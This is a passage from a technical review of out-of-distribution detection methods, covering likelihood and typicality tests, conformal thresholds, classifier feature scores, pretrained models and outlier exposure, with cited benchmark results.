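Rejecting inputs that have low density under the ID distribution doesn't require naming the outliers, but it does assume that they are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Zhang and Wischik trace this method to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, which treats the density of the outliers as constant. The likelihood ratio is then a constant divided by the ID density, so rejecting inputs with high ratios means rejecting those with low ID density.

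What counts as "evenly" depends on how the inputs are measured. For example, if an image has a single pixel whose brightness b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness is more unusual than another. If the file stores b² instead, the density of the stored number is 1/(2b), which is 5 for a dark pixel with b = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with b = 0.9. A density threshold would now reject bright pixels first, although the pictures are the same.

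The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies the ID and OOD densities at each point by the same factor, which cancels. Li and colleagues give this difference as one reason why density and the probability of being OOD are different quantities. However, density doesn't have the problem either when an input is outside the range of the ID distribution, because its ID density is zero in any coordinates.

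An input can also have high density and still be atypical. If a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 75 heads that almost every result is one of them, while 100 heads comes up about once in three trillion attempts. A detector that rejects improbable sequences would accept 100 heads more readily than any other sequence.

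The same happens with continuous data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If they were independent draws from N(0, 1), the density would be highest when all were zero, but nearly all images would lie at a distance of about 55 from that point.

### Street numbers that looked more familiar than the training images

Density-based detection seemed promising again once deep generative models could estimate the density of images. One common type, the normalising flow, learns a reversible transformation between images and random noise and uses it to calculate each image's density.

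Zhang and Wischik recount a surprising 2019 result from Eric Nalisnick and co-workers. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods (the model's density at an image) to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to new CIFAR-10 images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a flow that was trained on pictures of clothing but assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. It attributes such failures to flows learning correlations between neighbouring pixels and general-purpose transformations instead of what the images depict.

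One explanation is that the result is correct. Nalisnick and co-workers suggested that the street numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with a similar average but less variation, much as N(0, 0.01) sits inside N(0, 1). Zhang and Wischik agree that the result need not be paradoxical. In their version of the example, even a perfectly estimated density is higher on average for samples from the narrow distribution than for the data it was fitted to.

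Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the models. They find it implausible that the CIFAR-10 distribution would produce a house number, even after infinitely many draws. If they are right, house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, and the model's density estimate is wrong.

The mistake could be small. If there were a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible outliers, a model that moved just over 1% of the total probability evenly onto the outliers would make each of them more probable than any ID image. It would still produce an ID image about 99% of the time, so neither the quality of its images nor its average likelihood on ID data would reveal the mistake. With only 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% would be enough.

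The disagreement affects how much a designer has to know about the outliers. If the outliers have zero density, a perfect density model would detect them all without further description. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption of separate ranges reasonable but admit that nobody can test it. It is still an assumption about the outliers, though a much weaker one than a list of classes. It also leaves a hard estimation problem, because the model must be accurate about images it has never encountered.

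### Typicality tests and background models

To fix this, Nalisnick's group proposed a typicality test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The test compares an image's log-likelihood with the average for the training data and rejects the image if the two differ too much in either direction. Applied to coin flips, it would reject 100 heads for being too probable. The paper reports that the test worked on many of the difficult cases, but that its performance on the same pair of datasets varied widely between generative models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the observation that a model's typical inputs may lie outside its region of highest density.

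Zhang and colleagues object that the definition of "typical" is arbitrary. In the coin example, the typical sequences have close to 75 heads. Replacing one of them with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, but now 100 heads counts as normal and the removed sequence counts as an outlier. They suggest that when typicality tests work, it is because the tests compensate for a known error in the models. If a model wrongly assigns very high likelihoods to outliers, a test that rejects very high likelihoods will catch them.

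Other fixes divide the ID density by the density from a second model. Zhang and Wischik interpret these methods as likelihood ratio tests in which the designer has chosen the second model as a proxy for the unknown outlier distribution.

| Proxy for the outlier density | Kind of outlier for which it is suited |
|---|---|
| A constant | Spread evenly over all possible images |
| A model trained on a large, general image collection | Similar to that collection |
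| A model trained on perturbed ID images | The same backgrounds without the familiar objects |
| A density that halves for each extra bit in the compressed file | Simple images |
| A model that sees only small patches of ID images | The same local texture in a different arrangement |

On this reading, the ratio is the principled method, and the plain density is the special case where the proxy is constant. They say it is an open question how well one proxy works for many different outliers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained with perturbed images as stand-in outliers fail on certain OOD datasets.

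In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern flow model on each of three datasets and used the other two as outliers. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Each entry is an AUROC, and the last column uses the compressed file size as the correction.

| Training images | Outliers | Plain likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
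| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 |

In the first row, plain likelihood was higher for a random street number than for a random CIFAR-10 image nearly 90% of the time. Both repairs help a great deal in this case, which made the problem famous. For the model trained on faces, the complexity correction turns a moderately useful detector of CIFAR-10 images into one far worse than chance. Typicality does slightly worse than plain likelihood when the CIFAR-10 model is used to detect faces, because the likelihoods of the two datasets overlap and those of the faces are more concentrated around the average.

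### Whether better density models help

Li and colleagues argue that a better density model need not detect outliers better, so estimation error is not the whole problem. In their first example, ID data come from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(2, 1). The designer models the ID data as N(μ, 1) and chooses μ. The correct value, zero, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving μ far to the left fits the ID data very poorly but raises AUROC to 0.92, because the model then ranks inputs from left to right, in the same order as the likelihood ratio. With outliers from N(−2, 1), the same wrong model would have an AUROC of about 0.08.

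Zhang and colleagues had produced a similar effect with images. So that the true density would be known, they treated a flow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the ID distribution, then trained a second flow on 40,000 images generated by the first. Against CelebA faces, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second flow had 0.98. They take this as a reason to doubt that outliers of interest really overlap with ID data, because a wrong model can beat a perfect one in this way only if there is overlap.

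On real data, Li and colleagues fitted one normal distribution per ImageNet class to the internal features of a ResNet-50 classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with a uniform, uninformative one. The fit to ID data got worse, but OOD detection improved at every step. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA faces and tested whether they could detect CIFAR-10 images as OOD. Flows with better likelihoods on the faces were not consistently better at detection. The training loss of a diffusion transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, also failed as an OOD score.

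These experiments show that likelihood on ID data is a poor guide for choosing a detector. They do not settle the dispute about the cause, because none of the models fitted to real data is perfect. A model can improve its average likelihood on faces while still assigning the wrong likelihoods to images without faces. Under either explanation, a designer choosing among existing models cannot tell from ID data which model's errors are more helpful.

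### Controlling false alarms without any outliers

The impossibility results all concern the detection rate. The false alarm rate is much easier to control, and some recent methods offer guarantees for it without OOD data or any assumption about the shape of the ID distribution.

Conformal outlier tests do this by ranking. The designer sets aside n ID inputs that played no part in training and calculates a strangeness score for each. A new input then receives the p-value

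p = (1 + number of set-aside inputs at least as strange) / (n + 1),

and the detector rejects it if p is at most α. With 99 set-aside inputs and α = 0.05, the detector rejects the new input if no more than four of the 99 are as strange. If the new input is ID, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Like the guarantee on TRUECAM's label sets, this one requires new ID inputs to resemble the set-aside calibration inputs (formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information). The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration inputs, the rate for a particular set typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

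*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind, set at a quantile of the scores on held-out ID data. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) combines three detectors with separate thresholds and accepts an input only if all three do. According to the paper, the guarantee holds for each detector individually but not for the combination, and it does not ensure that every outlier is detected. Three detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, could together reject up to 15% of ID inputs.

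The ranking argument does not depend on the quality of the score. A detector that ignored the photograph and used a random number as its strangeness score would still satisfy the guarantee, with a 5% false alarm rate, but it would detect only 5% of the outliers, whatever they were.

Controlling false alarms is still useful. When the outliers come from new classes, a useless detector does harm only by raising false alarms, and a conformal threshold lets the designer choose how many to allow.

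### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues combine this kind of guarantee with a more informative score. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a flow to convert an image back into the noise that would have generated it. If the image is ID and the flow is perfect, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from N(0, 1), so a single image provides a large sample for a goodness-of-fit test.

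SITN computes the Anderson-Darling statistic, which compares the distribution of the numbers with the normal curve, and a second statistic, based on their frequency spectrum, which tests for repeating patterns. It converts each statistic into a quantile among ID images and uses the larger quantile as the image's score, so a high value of either statistic is enough to reject the image.

To set the threshold, Bomatter and colleagues split the held-out ID images in half, using one half to calculate the quantiles and the other to calibrate the combined score. With n held-out images and a target of α, they prove that the false alarm rate is at most

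α + 4 · √(log(4/δ) / n) + √(log(2/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 5,000, the size of their CIFAR-10 validation set, and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a target of 5% to become almost 20%. Bringing the margin down to one percentage point would take about a million images. The bound is very cautious, however, and in their test on CIFAR-10 the actual false alarm rate stayed close to the target. A poor flow makes the detector miss more outliers but does not spoil the control of false alarms.

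SITN reached an AUROC of 0.91 or more on five of the six pairs in the table above, including 0.946 for street numbers against CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood reached 0.105. This is good evidence that a detector can catch outliers without samples or a description of them. On the remaining pair, faces against CIFAR-10, SITN reached 0.671, which is better than the alternatives but still not good.

These two results would differ more in use than their AUROCs suggest. If the scores of ID images and outliers both followed normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that falsely flags 5% of ID images would catch nearly three quarters of the street numbers but only about 15% of the faces, although the guarantee would be the same in both cases.

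The two statistics also detect some departures better than others, as Janssen's theorem would suggest. Across 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC averaged 0.85, but it was 0.97 for JPEG compression and 0.60 for altered contrast, which the typicality test detected better. SITN can also reject ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves traces of the background in the noise. Bomatter and colleagues knew that no single test detects every form of dependence and chose to look for repeating patterns, so an unfamiliar image will pass if its noise has the right distribution and no such pattern.

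They state that they cannot control the share of missed outliers without assuming some relationship between the ID and OOD distributions. In their own analysis, they assume that outliers differ only in the variance of the noise, which changes how far they tend to lie from the centre of the data. The detection rate then depends mainly on the Anderson-Darling statistic, which is sensitive to a wrong variance.

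## What scores from an ordinary classifier can detect

SITN needs a generative model of the training images, while most OOD detectors need only the classifier the designer already has, because they calculate a score from its outputs or internal features. This takes little computation and no retraining. But an outlier gets an unusual score only if training on the ID classes left something in the network that responds to it.

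### Five scores and the outliers that suit them

The classifier's second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers, the features h. The last layer computes one logit f_k for each class k from these features. The table gives five common scores, written so that a higher value means a more familiar input.

| Score | Formula | Outliers it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j) | Those that leave the classifier undecided between its classes |
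| Energy, with the sign reversed | log Σ_k exp(f_k) | Those that give low logits for every class |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k) | Those with features far from every class average |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | −(distance from h to its r-th nearest training example) | Those with features in a sparse region of the training data |
| Ensemble disagreement | −(H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)) | Those on which separately trained models disagree |

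Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 10 for dog and 6.8 for cat, and an airplane photograph has 1.6 and −1.6. Softmax gives dog a probability of 0.96 in both cases, but the energy score is 10.04 for the dog photograph and 1.64 for the airplane. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR@95 over six outlier datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

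Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the density of the inputs, but the training loss does not guarantee this. Adding 5 to both of the airplane's logits would raise its energy score by 5 without changing its softmax outputs or any loss computed from them. Training on labels determines the differences between logits but not their common level, so energy is useful only if that level happens to be lower for outliers.

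The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from each class mean μ_k, relative to their usual spread, given by the covariance matrix S. A deviation of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the variance is 9, but adds 36 where the variance is 0.25. The score is therefore well suited to detecting outliers that deviate in directions where ID features barely vary. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists the nearest-neighbour score among the more recent methods. This score does not require each class to form a single cluster.

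To measure ensemble disagreement, the designer trains several copies of the classifier from different random starting points. The disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. In a two-class example, one model gives dog a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, and each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the disagreement is about 0.368. If both models answer 0.5, the average prediction is equally uncertain but the disagreement is zero. Researchers call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which model is right, and distinguish it from the ambiguity of the picture itself.

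### What the classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. With dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. To recognize cats, the network had only needed to separate them from vehicles, and dogs share the features that distinguish cats from vehicles. In a related test, a smaller network that had been trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

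*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains how training removes features that could help detect outliers. A network can separate K classes using only K − 1 directions in its feature space. If every training image is a microscope slide, whatever distinguishes slides from street scenes is the same for all classes and does not help predict the label. Representing it therefore does not reduce the loss, and common techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourage the network from representing it.

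One paper examines classifiers for eight specialised image collections, including satellite images, food and clothing. For six of them, the effective number of directions in which the features varied was close to the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. The paper proves a bound for this situation. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution features differ by at most ε within the class directions, and both have an average squared length of at most τ² outside them, the distributions of their nearest-neighbour scores can differ by at most about ε + 4τ². When ε and τ² are both small, no threshold on that score separates the two groups well.

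An ordinary classifier can also work as a detector when outliers differ strongly in the class directions, because ε is then large and the bound no longer rules out detection. A cat-dog classifier that relies on ear shape might give a rabbit very unusual features, even if nobody anticipated rabbits. Nor does a classifier always lose all features outside the class directions. In 38 of 40 train-test splits, these features were larger for outliers than for ID images.

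Yang, Kar and colleagues restored some of the missing information by training the classifier to imitate part of DINOv2, a large vision model that had learned from varied unlabelled images. For outliers from other domains, this reduced FPR@95 by an average of about 12 percentage points with the Mahalanobis score and 13 with nearest neighbours. The designer did not have to specify the outliers, but the improvement came from a model already trained on many other kinds of image.

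### Confidence far from the training data

An input very far from the training data can also receive a confident label. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

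Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. If the dog logit is 0.3α and the cat logit is 0.1α, the softmax output for dog is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The theorem covers almost every starting input, provided no two classes have exactly the same slopes in the same region. Dividing all logits by a fixed number does not help, because a larger α cancels the effect.

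The energy score can fail in the same way. It is at least as high as the largest logit, so it grows without limit if any logit does. The Mahalanobis score would detect these inputs, because the logits can grow apart only if the features move in a straight line away from the class averages, which makes the distance grow without limit.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, since pixel values lie in a fixed range. It matters more for inputs such as laboratory measurements, where a misplaced decimal point can produce an enormous value. The theorem also does not apply to radial basis function networks. Their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so all classes receive nearly equal probabilities far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*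 (2023) proves that, even in a ReLU network, an added class can dominate the known classes far from the data. These guarantees concern distant inputs and help little with a near outlier such as a fox.

### Features that help with one kind of outlier and hurt with another

Even when the network has useful features, a detector may give them too little weight. Li and colleagues measured this problem separately from that of missing features. They used four classifiers trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three sets of outliers: ImageNet-OOD (objects from other classes), Textures (close-up patterns), and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals).

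For each combination, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to separate ID from OOD images using the features of both, and tested it on held-out images. The oracle still made errors on the difficult datasets. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, because the features do not distinguish those inputs. A nonlinear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses, so the oracle's error is an upper estimate of the irreducible error.

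Li and colleagues then tested how much the Mahalanobis score would improve if it used only relevant features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that performed best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

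Selecting these directions requires OOD examples, and examples of one kind may not help with detecting another. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Janssen's theorem implies a similar trade-off for small shifts in unknown directions. Two existing methods are meant to identify the relevant directions from ID data alone, but for the vision transformers they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score and sometimes did worse. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped on Textures for some models but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

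*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint that discusses Li and colleagues' argument, reports a similar gap. Balachandran recorded how a network's features changed when he switched off some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of an input. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them from ID inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. In the hardest case, where the outliers were messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors reached between 0.51 and 0.60.

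These experiments support a moderate version of the claim about anticipated inputs. The network often contains information that would reveal an outlier, but finding that information takes some knowledge of what the outliers look like.

### When uncertainty about the label is misleading

A classifier can be less confident about an ordinary photograph than about an outlier. Li and colleagues tested logit-based scores with 14 ImageNet models and the same three outlier datasets. FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for the softmax score and was also above 60% for energy, entropy and the largest logit. On the "striped" images in Textures, all of these scores performed at about chance.

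The opposite mistake occurs with ImageNet photographs that show several objects. These photographs have more than one reasonable label, so the classifier spreads its probability among those labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 0.6. Rejecting such a photograph counts as a false alarm but may still lower the total loss.

The problem is smaller for some scores based on features. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 models. When the ID images were ones the classifier had mislabelled, detection became much worse for softmax-type scores but hardly changed for NNGuide and GRAM, which make more use of the network's features. A detector can therefore do more than find the classifier's likely mistakes, although it still depends on the outliers having different features from the ID images.

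Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after fine-tuning it on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The outliers came from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which is derived from questions about Wikipedia. FPR@95 was 95–96% for SNLI and, according to the results table, 83–88% for QNLI (the main text gives a figure above 92%). A random score would accept 95% of the outliers, so detection on SNLI was no better than chance.

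That failure may do little harm. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is covariate shift, and BART may well label the caption pairs correctly. FPR@95 does not measure BART's accuracy on them.

### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear with more data?

Ensembles and Bayesian models can distinguish label uncertainty, as with an ambiguous picture, from epistemic uncertainty, where equally good models disagree. But Li and colleagues argue that having high epistemic uncertainty is not the same as being an outlier. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible parameters, and narrows it as data arrive. With unlimited ID data, they argue, the distribution collapses to a single setting of the parameters, so epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, even for outliers.

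To test this, they took features from a ResNet-18 and trained a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the distribution over the layer's weights with a normal distribution. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single model without epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a model predicts w · x, where w is its one unknown weight, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With noise of variance 1 and n observations, the variance of the prediction at x = 2 is about 12/n. It falls from 0.12 with 100 observations to 0.0012 with 10,000, although no training input is above 1. The prediction becomes more certain only because the model assumes that the same straight line continues beyond the training inputs.

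Not every Bayesian model makes such an assumption. A Gaussian process places a prior on whole functions instead of on a fixed set of weights. Suppose that, before any data arrive, each function value follows N(0, 1) and the correlation between the values at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d). Even if unlimited data reveal the function exactly between 0 and 1, the variance at a distance d beyond that range remains

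1 − exp(−2d).

At x = 2 this is 0.86, and more ID data will not reduce it. Li and colleagues' argument about unlimited data therefore does not apply to this model, or to some models with priors on weights. For example, if one pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the data provide no information about that pixel's weight in a linear model. If the prior on that weight is independent of the others, uncertainty about the weight never shrinks.

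However, a prior over functions does not by itself guarantee that the model stays uncertain outside the training range. If the correlation is exp(−d²/2) instead, the functions are so smooth that their values between 0 and 1 determine them everywhere, and the variance at x = 2 eventually falls to zero. In both models, the variance also falls to zero at any point inside the training range, so an outlier at 0.5 would go unnoticed. In choosing the prior, the designer makes a general assumption about how far an input must be from the training data before the model becomes uncertain, and about how that distance is measured.

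Li and colleagues criticise a method with function-space priors, among others, but their experiment tests only the Bayesian last layer. They do establish that epistemic uncertainty and the probability of being OOD are different quantities. The prior determines whether epistemic uncertainty remains a useful guide to that probability as data accumulate.

### What large pretrained models change

If a classifier lacks features because its training data were too narrow, broader data should help, and Li and colleagues found that they did. Across 54 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better OOD detection, at least up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the choice of pretraining data had more influence.

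Improvement was slow on ImageNet-OOD, the hardest dataset. With the largest model tested, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was pretrained on 142 million images, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the best of six standard scores performed worse than the oracle. Using OOD data to choose features would have closed much of the remaining gap.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, report a more favourable result with DINOv3, a newer family of models. They left the models unchanged and fitted one normal distribution to the features of ID images, without using class labels or examples of outliers. Their detector scored each image by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from the overall average. The table gives the detector's AUROC on three near-OOD tests. ImageNet-200 is a set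 of 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain images of other classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features, gave almost the same results when the features came from the largest pretrained model. On the two ImageNet tests, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small pretrained model to 0.005 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the pretrained features improve.

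They found a similar trend in language. On CLINC150, where the outliers are user requests outside the supported categories, AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the Qwen3 language model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But when the outliers were sentences from other text collections, the largest Qwen3 model reached only 0.951, while BERT, a much older model, reached 0.965.

Like SITN's results, these show that a designer does not always need samples of the outliers. But the pretraining data may already have included such images, as ImageNet included some of the held-out dog breeds in Techapanurak and Okatani's test. Li and colleagues found that classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, detected those images much better, with almost no change in ID accuracy.

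The benefit also depends on what the pretraining data cover. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, with nearest-neighbour scoring and no further training, DINOv2 detected outliers to ImageNet far better than the other pretrained models tested. But in Yang, Kar and colleagues' specialised collections, DINOv2 features gave an FPR@95 of 1.1% for images from other domains and 81% for new classes from the same domain. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on a task about almonds from its dataset of industrial images. Standard CLIP labelled only 20% of the ID images correctly, and CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones.

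In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an especially difficult test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. It contains 655 photographs that had an ImageNet label but show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tested EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, with 21 detection scores and report the result of the best one for each dataset. FPR@95 was 1.2% for a set of plant photographs and 17% for NINCO, but 65% for the new images. DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, did only slightly better, at 64.4%.

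The 655 photographs are in the dataset only because people mistook them for ImageNet classes, so they are not typical outliers. They show that, even after large-scale pretraining, the same classifier can detect one kind of new class very well and another poorly.

### Giving a model the names of the outliers

Vision-language models such as CLIP make it possible to describe outliers in words. The model converts images and text into vectors in the same space, and it classifies an image by finding the class name with the most similar vector. A designer can add "negative" labels for things outside the known classes. With A_in as the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the known class names and A_neg as the same sum over the negative labels, the NegLabel score is

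A_in / (A_in + A_neg).

An image of an airplane might match "dog" better than "cat", but it would match "airplane" better than either. If "airplane" is on the negative list, A_neg is large and the score is low.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists on their 655 photographs. The figures are averages over eight vision-language models. The score in the row for suggested outlier categories includes an extra penalty term.

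| Negative labels | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven ordinary scores for each model) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known class names | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% |
| About 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 13.8% |

With the correct names, the models detected most of the outliers without being given any of the photographs as examples. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the image features are good enough and that the list of names is the limiting factor. However, the correct list is also much shorter, with only 522 names compared with about 19,600 in the list of close relatives, so it leaves out thousands of irrelevant labels that might match an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Adding the correct names to the longer list would show how much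 of the improvement comes from including them and how much comes from leaving out the irrelevant labels.

The list of close relatives requires much less advance knowledge. The designer has to expect outliers that resemble the known classes, but a language model supplies the candidates. Using this list reduced the error for every model tested, though even the best model still accepted about half of the outliers. Adding the dictionary words made almost no difference on these photographs, but on several other datasets, including NINCO, the combined list worked better than either list alone.

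## Training a detector on example outliers

Only a model that links images with text can use the names of outliers. For an ordinary classifier, the designer needs pictures of outliers, which can be used to train the classifier or just to choose the detector's settings. In both cases, it is hard to know whether the detector will also reject outliers that look nothing like those pictures.

### Outlier exposure

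Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on a large, varied collection of auxiliary outliers, which need not include the outliers of deployment. For a classifier, the loss is

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over labelled ID images + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over auxiliary outliers.

The first term is the ordinary training loss. Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to its K classes, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction matches the target. In the second term, x′ is an outlier and the target u gives every class the same probability, 1/K. The number α sets how much the outliers count relative to the ID images.

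For a picture of an airplane, the second term of the cat-dog classifier's loss is −½ log p(dog) − ½ log p(cat). If the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.96, this term equals 1.63. Its minimum is 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5, so training pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities. The largest softmax output, which was useless for detecting the airplane, then becomes a good outlier score.

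*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a more general version in which the second term can be any loss that suits the model, so the model doesn't need labels. Generative models can assign higher likelihoods to images of street numbers than to their training images, and Hendrycks and colleagues also used outlier exposure to reduce this problem.

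### An extra class for everything else

Outlier exposure still leaves the cat-dog classifier with only two answers. The designer could instead add a third output for "none of these" and train the classifier to choose it for the auxiliary outliers. The probability of this third class is then a direct estimate of how likely an input is to be an outlier.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared these methods by working out what each would learn from unlimited training data. Their answer depends on the share of training examples at x that are ID,

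r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_aux(x)),

where p_aux is the density of the auxiliary outliers and λ is their weight relative to the ID images. Dividing through by p_in(x) turns this into 1 / (1 + λ · p_aux(x)/p_in(x)). So r is a likelihood ratio in another form, but its numerator describes the training outliers, which may differ from those of deployment.

With outlier exposure, a share r of the training signal at x has the usual class probabilities as its target, and the remaining 1 − r has 1/K for each class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, so the classifier learns to give class k the probability r · p(k | x) + (1 − r)/K. With the extra class, it learns r · p(k | x) for each known class and 1 − r for "none of these". The resulting scores are below, where m is the top class probability of a perfect classifier that considers only ID images.

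| Training | Score | Value with unlimited data | Airplane with r = 0.05, m = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | One minus the probability of the extra class | r | 0.05 |
| Extra class | Largest probability of a known class | r · m | 0.048 |
| Outlier exposure | Largest softmax output | r · (m − 1/K) + 1/K | 0.523 |

Training the energy score to separate ID images from outliers leads to the same ranking as r, and so does training a separate binary classifier to separate them. In practice, outlier exposure, the extra class and a classifier trained jointly with an outlier detector also performed similarly. Their average FPR@95 across five combinations of ID and auxiliary data was between 18% and 20%, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier.

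The differences between outlier exposure and an extra outlier class can still matter in unusual cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction from a photograph of that side is a probability of 1/K for each of the K countries. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for them. Its score therefore cannot separate the common side of a coin from a poker chip, although they look quite different and the designer supplied examples of both. An extra class separates them easily. The confusion does little harm if the aim is to avoid wrong answers, because the classifier can only guess the country from the common side.

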